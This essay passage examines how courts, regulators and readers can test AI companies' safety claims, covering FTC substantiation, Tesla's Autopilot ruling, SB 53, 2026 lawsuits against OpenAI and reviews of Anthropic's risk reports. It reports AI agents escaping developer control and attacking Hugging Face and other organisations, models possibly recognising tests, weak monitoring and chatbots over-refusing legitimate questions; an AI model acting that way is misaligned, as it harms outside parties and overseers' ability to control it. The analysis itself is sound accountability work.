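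In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's lawsuit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading claim of fact when used with advertisements comparing Papa John's sauce and dough with its competitors'. Pizza Hut still lost because it had no evidence that the claims had influenced buyers. By the same reasoning, "We build safe AI" would probably be puffery on a billboard, but above a table of test results it would be a claim about the tests.

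### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in the United States under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that when deciding whether an advertisement is deceptive, it asks what a reasonable consumer would take the advertisement to mean. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how that group would understand it.

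Advertisers also need evidence before they make a claim, a requirement known as substantiation. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, it is unlawful to make an objective claim about a product without a reasonable basis "at the time the claim is made", even if the claim turns out to be true. A claim about safety features requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

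If an advertisement cites evidence, as in "tests prove", the FTC expects the firm to have at least that much evidence. If it cites none, the agency considers, among other things, what would happen if the claim were false, how much it would cost to gather evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. If the supplier of the hospital's dosing model advertised that "tests prove" the model is safe on adult wards, the supplier would need results from patients like the ones on those wards, and a high score on medical exam questions would not be enough.

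The rule relies on experts to know what good evidence looks like. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because AI researchers have not agreed on a test that a safe chatbot must pass.

### Weapons scanners and "Autopilot"

The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in November 2024, when it accused Evolv Technologies of deceiving buyers of its weapons scanners. Thousands of schools, hospitals and stadiums used the scanners. The BBC, whose own investigations had contradicted the company, reported that Evolv claimed its AI could detect all weapons. The FTC's complaint described an incident in which a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student there.

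Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, supported the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first charge as one of false and unsubstantiated claims about how well the scanner worked. The proposed settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing, so the case shows what the agency will pursue but is not a finding that Evolv broke the law.

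In California's case against Tesla, an administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in 2025 on the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla used for features that only assist a driver. The judge concluded that both names were misleading and that using them broke state law, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted that decision on 16 December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the name "Autopilot" "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

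The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department softened this and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Tesla complied and kept its licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

Tesla didn't need the word "safe" to mislead people about safety, because a driver who thinks the car can drive itself may stop watching the road. The judge's remark about ambiguity could also apply to a developer that uses "safe" to mean "polite" and lets customers think it means "harmless". But the Tesla case was easier than a case about a chatbot would be, because everyone could compare the name with what the car did. The state also had a strong way to enforce its decision, because Tesla needs a licence to sell cars in California. AI developers need no such licence to sell a model.

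### "Light" and "low tar" cigarettes

Tobacco companies sold "light" and "low tar" cigarettes for decades to smokers who worried about their health. The US Justice Department sued the companies in 1999, and in August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that they had defrauded the public.

The labels were based on a real measurement. A laboratory machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, and technicians weighed the tar it collected. Many light cigarettes had tiny holes around the filter that let in air. If half of each puff was air, the machine collected about half as much tar. But people smoke to get nicotine, and they make up for a weak cigarette by taking bigger puffs, smoking more, or covering the holes with their lips or fingers. Smokers of light brands took in about as much tar and nicotine as other smokers.

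Kessler was persuaded largely by the companies' own documents. Their scientists had known for decades how smokers compensated, and their marketing staff knew that people chose light brands as a healthier cigarette or as an alternative to quitting. The companies knew that the machine's reading was accurate but that their customers misunderstood it.

Kessler banned "light", "low tar", "mild" and any other term that implied a lower health risk. She also ordered the companies to publish corrections on five subjects, including addiction, second-hand smoke and the lack of any real benefit from light cigarettes. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009, and Congress restricted the same kind of labels that year. The corrections didn't appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017 because the companies kept disputing the wording. By then Marlboro Lights had been renamed Marlboro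 Gold, and smokers could still tell which cigarettes had been sold as lights.

A safety benchmark can mislead in the same way as the smoking machine. For the most part, the models that Golchin and Wetter tested refused harmful requests only when the wording was alarming. A developer that knew this about its own model and advertised only the refusals would be acting much like the tobacco companies. To win a similar case, though, a government would have to prove what the developer knew. Kessler had decades of internal memos, and no court has made comparable findings about an AI developer.

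### California's ban on false statements about catastrophe

California has a rule specifically for AI. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids companies that it calls frontier developers to say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose, or about what they are doing to control those risks. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

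The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
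- escape the control of its developer or user.

Stock market losses don't count under this rule, and neither does the risk from information people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A false promise that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager would therefore fall outside the rule, however serious the result.

The ban covers exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety. If a company invented a catastrophic risk to impress investors, as some critics suspect, it could be breaking the law. The law exempts a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely believes something absurd isn't protected. Amodei's forecast about the internet would probably qualify for the exemption, because he gave his reasons and described what *could* happen.

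Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, including adding this exception, dropping the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company the penalty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The ban on false statements about catastrophe applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only the large ones, so the statute sets no fine for smaller developers that make such statements.

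A cautious lawyer might respond to SB 53 by advising executives not to discuss catastrophe at all, which would leave the public knowing less. The law partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. But it doesn't require them to write essays like Amodei's or to let staff like Hubinger speak frankly.

SB 53 also makes a developer's published framework enforceable, but only until the developer changes it. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group cannot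 take this allegation to court under SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but the order doesn't invalidate existing ones (Loyola University Chicago, *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*).

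### The safety that people are entitled to expect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with injuries caused by products rather than statements about them. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The directive came into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Rules from 1985 still govern older products.

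The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. If a company builds another developer's defective model into its own product, the injured person can claim against both. The directive can therefore apply to a model even though, as Snover points out, it is only a component.

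A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What a person is entitled to expect depends on what the public can fairly expect, regardless of what the particular victim believed. The court must consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

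This partly solves Habli's problem with products that have no stated purpose. Even if a developer refuses to say what its chatbot is for, the court will ask how people would foreseeably use it. A company that advertises a chatbot as suitable for teenagers gives the public grounds to expect more of it. Warnings help the company less because, according to the directive's preamble, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

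The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or invasion of privacy by themselves, so it defines harm more narrowly than many AI researchers do. Only individuals can claim, so a business like Hugging Face could not use it after a cyberattack. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It is unknown how European judges will decide what people are entitled to expect from a chatbot.

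### The American lawsuits of 2026

State governments have begun to test safety claims about AI under older consumer laws, but none of their suits had gone to trial by early December. Florida sued first, on 1 June, alleging that OpenAI and Altman were liable because the company had hidden serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In September the state asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

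Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the shared allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged emotional dependence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices, and Arkansas also wants limits on testing advanced AI, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

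OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Those safeguards could affect what a judge orders OpenAI to do, but they can't show that its earlier statements were accurate when it made them.

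The states also allege that OpenAI misled users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately. This may be easier to judge than whether ChatGPT is "safe", because the company's records should show which tests it ran, what the results were and what it told the public.

#### OpenAI's own warnings as evidence

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its experiments, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public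 nuisance statute, not SB 53.

California argues in its complaint that OpenAI could have foreseen this attack because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". A company that publicly calls its product dangerous will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, a risk that people who see warnings as free advertising tend to overlook.

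OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point could help OpenAI if the question is whether its precautions were reasonable for the industry. It doesn't address the charge of deception, because a promise of constant oversight is no more accurate if competitors also lose track of their agents.

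Oregon sued OpenAI the next day for $2 billion. The state's attorney general accused the company of lying to parents about how safe ChatGPT is (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

#### The FTC's demands

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law. It requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency could use these to compare what each company advertised with the evidence the company had at the time. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

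### Which uses of "safe" a court could test

The statements in this table are typical examples, except for the one about the strongest safeguards, which comes from Anthropic's spokesperson.

| Statement | Could a court test it? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of what we do" | Hardly ever | It is probably puffery unless more specific claims accompany it |
| "Our AI is safe" | Only in context | What the audience took it to mean, for which use |
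| "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | Partly | A comparison with competitors, if experts can agree how to rank them |
| "Suitable for teenagers" | Largely | Tests with that age group in mind, and records of harm |
| "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" | Yes | The test results, and whether the requests resemble real ones |
| "We monitor every experiment" | Yes | Logs, alerts and the testimony of staff |
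| "The risk of catastrophe is low" | Only in part | Whether the company believed it and had reasonable grounds |

Courts are better at establishing what a company did and knew than at estimating the probability of something that has never happened. A judge could find that Anthropic had no reasonable basis for calling a risk low, but neither the judge nor the company's own engineers could establish that the true risk was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

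Much safetywashing would also survive a lawsuit. A developer that presents a real gain in general ability as progress in safety may have said nothing false, so a plaintiff would have to prove that the overall impression misled people about something that mattered to them.

These rules can give vague claims an advantage over specific ones. A prosecutor can check a developer's published failure rate, the test behind it and the conditions of use, but has almost nothing to check if the developer merely calls itself "responsible". SB 53 reduces that advantage by requiring large developers to publish specific documents, and the European directive does so by allowing a product to be judged even if its maker has promised nothing.

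## How to tell hazard analysis from promotion

Courts will examine only a few of the claims that AI companies make, so readers have to judge the rest from what the companies publish. Readers may be inclined to start by asking what a company gains from its claim.

Suppose an electrician inspects an old house and tells the owner that the wiring could start a fire. He would earn $8,000 for replacing it. A retired neighbour who wants nothing gives her the same warning. Either man could be right or wrong:

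| | The wiring is dangerous | The wiring is fine |
|---|---|---|
| The electrician, who wants the job | He profits from a true warning | He profits from a false one |
| The neighbour, who gains nothing | He gives good advice | He makes an honest mistake |

An electrician who warns an owner about dangerous wiring may profit from the repair, but that doesn't tell her whether the wiring is dangerous. She can ask to see the scorched socket or have someone else test the insulation, and the meter reading won't depend on who takes it. The electrician's motive matters mainly for claims she can't check, such as that the worst damage is inside the wall. So it makes sense to examine the claim first, and to consider the speaker only for whatever can't be checked.

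A claim can also be true when the speaker hasn't shown that it is. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and crude answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A good hazard analysis lets readers see why they should believe the conclusion, and the criteria that follow from this apply to warnings as well as assurances.

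### A named harm and a route to it

A hazard analysis names a harm and explains how it could happen. Readers can then check each step, and engineers can decide where to put a control. "AI could be catastrophic" gives readers nothing to check. Amodei's warning about the internet was better because he gave the means, the damage and a time frame, though no probability.

A company can pass off a vivid story as hazard analysis. Details make a story more believable but less likely, since each is one more thing that has to happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance. Readers should look for evidence about each step, and distinguish the steps somebody has demonstrated from those that have only been imagined.

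### A threshold fixed beforehand

As Manheim argued, a test means little unless somebody has decided beforehand which results would count as failure. A developer can fake this by setting a threshold that its model is sure to pass, or by moving the threshold when a model gets close.

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time, which is why Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's central principle is trust. Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has sections on new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better than the old ones, and the company could make this easier to believe by reporting its results against both for a while.

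A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results, chosen in advance, because otherwise the developer can pick the convenient rule after seeing the number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, against a threshold of 2. Anthropic was just below the threshold if the best estimate has to reach 2, but over it if the company has to act unless it can rule out a doubling.

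### Marginal risk

A company can overstate or understate its product's marginal risk, which is the risk the product adds to what already exists. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeed with web searches and older AI models, and 55 succeed with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is 5 in 1,000. The company exaggerates the danger if it attributes all 55 successes to the new model, and hides it if it says that fraudsters could succeed without the model.

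The usual trick is to choose a convenient baseline. Suppose four companies release equally capable models in the same month, and any one model would be enough to raise the number of successful frauds from 50 to 80. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because the other three would have had the same effect. Yet there are 30 more frauds than if none of them had released a model.

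Readers therefore need to know the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk, and the baseline against which the marginal risk is measured. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's policy is meant to give the absolute risk even when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

### Error rates and negative results

A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of an alarming result through luck alone, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Publishing only that result would make the model look dangerous. A company can also hide a model's dangers by publishing only the reassuring results, so readers need to know the number of tests run and the result of each.

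Anthropic gave good advice on this in a post that Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an "eval" is a test of a model). It recommended reporting statistical uncertainty, checking AI graders against human experts, recording the set-up so that others can repeat the test, and measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that only counts refusals, but it would fail people in a crisis.

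As that chatbot shows, a company can fake an error rate by making one kind of error worse to reduce the kind people are counting. It can also publish dozens of minor failures to look frank and leave out the one that would change its conclusion.

### Outside access

People inside a company often hold the same assumptions, and they may own stock in it. Outside evaluators can check the steps that insiders take for granted. A company can undermine this check by choosing friendly evaluators, showing them little, or keeping the right to edit what they write.

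In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

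Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop anything. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly found fault with the company's evidence in its reviews. Limited access may be a bigger problem. In September Anthropic promised to give evaluators much the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that the promise has not entirely held up in practice, partly because companies also have trade secrets to protect.

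### A finding that could change the decision

A test is useful for safety only if some possible result would lead the developer to do something different. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 met this standard, since the company considered what it had learned about misuse before releasing the full model. A developer can pretend to meet the standard by testing after it has settled on a launch date, or by promising to stop only if it finds something its tests could never detect.

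In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz replied that he saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong. The promise may be sincere, but it would mean more if Amodei had named a result that would change his mind.

Written policies are a poor guide to how companies will decide. In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Meta overtook Google DeepMind, whose score had been twice Meta's nine months earlier. Meta may have improved its practices that quickly, but a company can also raise its score by writing a better document. Google DeepMind objected that the scores left out some of its safety work.

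### A cost to the speaker

The last criterion is about the speaker, and it is most useful where outsiders can't check the claim. A company may show that it means what it says by giving something up. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when this is true, using the example of job applicants who go to college partly to show employers that they are able. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

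Let *b* be what a company gains if people believe it is careful about safety. Let *c*ₛ be the net cost of some act to a sincere company, and *c*ᵢ the net cost to an insincere one. The act separates the two only if

*c*ₛ < *b* < *c*ᵢ.

If *b* is smaller than both costs, neither company will do it. If *b* is larger than both costs, both companies will do it, and an observer learns nothing about which is sincere.

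An audit shows where the difference in cost might come from. Suppose it takes $20 million of staff time at either company, and a reputation for safety is worth $50 million. The insincere company has neglected its safeguards, and there is a 60% chance that the auditors will discover and publish this, which would cost it $150 million in lost business. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.6 × 150 = $110 million, so only the sincere company invites the auditors. If each company can veto the auditors' report, and the chance that the bad news gets out falls to 10%, the insincere company's expected cost falls to 20 + 0.1 × 150 = $35 million. Both companies will then invite the auditors, as long as customers don't notice the veto.

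Withholding a model is more ambiguous. In this example, either company loses $300 million in sales by doing so, but the sincere company values preventing the harm at $200 million, so its net cost is $100 million.

| Act (millions of dollars) | Cost to a sincere company | Gain | Cost to an insincere company | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit that the company can't censor | 20 | 50 | 110 | Only the sincere company |
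| Audit with a veto | 20 | 50 | 35 | Both |
| Withholding a model quietly | 100 | 150 | 300 | Only the sincere company |
| Withholding a model with great publicity | 100 | 350 | 300 | Both |

The last two rows differ only by $200 million worth of attention and new customers. When a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders usually don't know which row applies. Amodei, in a reply quoted by thezvi, said that Anthropic had models of this class in February and waited until June to release them generally, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. That would be a large cost, but nobody outside the company can say whether it exceeded the benefit.

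Actions that attract little publicity can be better evidence of sincerity. In the same reply, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers. Keeping the filters therefore loses Anthropic some business and earns it few headlines. Even so, an insincere company might keep strict filters for fear of being sued after an attack.

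Imbrie and his co-authors also describe signals in which a company "ties its hands" by making a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. Anthropic's promise to pause was such a signal, but the company later withdrew it and was able to bear the consequences. Companies seem to care how others read these signals. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner, then on OpenAI's board, that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

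Even a perfect costly signal shows only that a company believes what it says. The company can still be wrong, just as the neighbour in the example could be sincere and still be wrong about the wiring.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covers February to July 2026. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

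The report does well on naming harms and routes. Anthropic built the section on misalignment around eight claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also assessed each route to harm separately, so a critic can attack one step at a time. It listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. (One part is a review of the assessment by Claude, which hardly counts as outside access.)

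Anthropic also published results that made it look bad. It disclosed that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses failures such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have kept quiet about these. But Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, so few customers or investors will find them.

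METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

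They agreed that the risk was probably low, but found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They accepted the rating mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have got too good an impression, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the rest.

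The rating therefore looks right for the models of July 2026, but it depends mostly on an "inability" argument, which needs rechecking with every new model. An advertisement that said "independent experts agree the risk is low" would be accurate, but it would leave out the experts' most important finding.

The review also came too late to affect the decisions it assessed, as did METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the warning reached the public almost four months later. Such a review can still influence how Anthropic handles its next model, but a reviewer with the power to delay a release would have to finish before the release.

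### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had forced it to act. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

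Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use them when the run begins.

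Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland expects this to have more effect than the training delay, though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to every new model, whereas the training delay happens once.

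These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. They also don't measure whether the delay achieved what Amodei said it was for. If a thief could have stolen the model's weights in November but not in January, the six-week delay was worthwhile, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The delay should be judged by how much Anthropic's security and alignment improved, but the company hasn't published the standard it is waiting to meet.

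*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the Tech Trenches blog, similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. But the post also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, and the company had less reason to boast there than in Amodei's essay.

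The delay may not pass the test for a costly signal. It drew considerable publicity, including the Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. If the essay caused the rise, an insincere company would have been happy to delay too. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major index, and the delay had already been public for a month. The rise is therefore weak evidence about whether investors saw the delay as a sacrifice.

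A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. That step may be a better sign, because the company would keep funding the work long after the headlines, and outside evaluators could check what those researchers do.

### When the criteria conflict

Publishing evidence can help attackers or speed up competitors. Anthropic removed much of what METR had learned about how AI was accelerating the company's own research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

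He also said the details were commercially sensitive, and readers can't tell why Anthropic removed any given passage. A partial solution is to let outsiders see everything and report whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic could go further by labelling each redaction "dangerous" or "commercial" and letting METR confirm the labels. The public would then rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which would make METR's independence more important.

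Deep access and independence can also conflict. An evaluator needs to understand the company's systems, and the people who understand them best have often worked there or have friends who do. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for access also has a reason to be lenient. A law requiring companies to grant access would remove that reason, but evaluators could still have personal ties to the company.

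A fixed threshold can keep a company from acting on what it learns. If a company discovers that its old test measures the wrong thing, it would be foolish to keep using it just to look consistent. Outsiders can still judge a change of test if the company explains it before the next model's results come in.

Finally, the most expensive precaution isn't always the most useful. A company that cared about safety would start by closing the internet connection that let Claude models attack real organisations, but doing so doesn't show whether the company is sincere, because it costs almost nothing.
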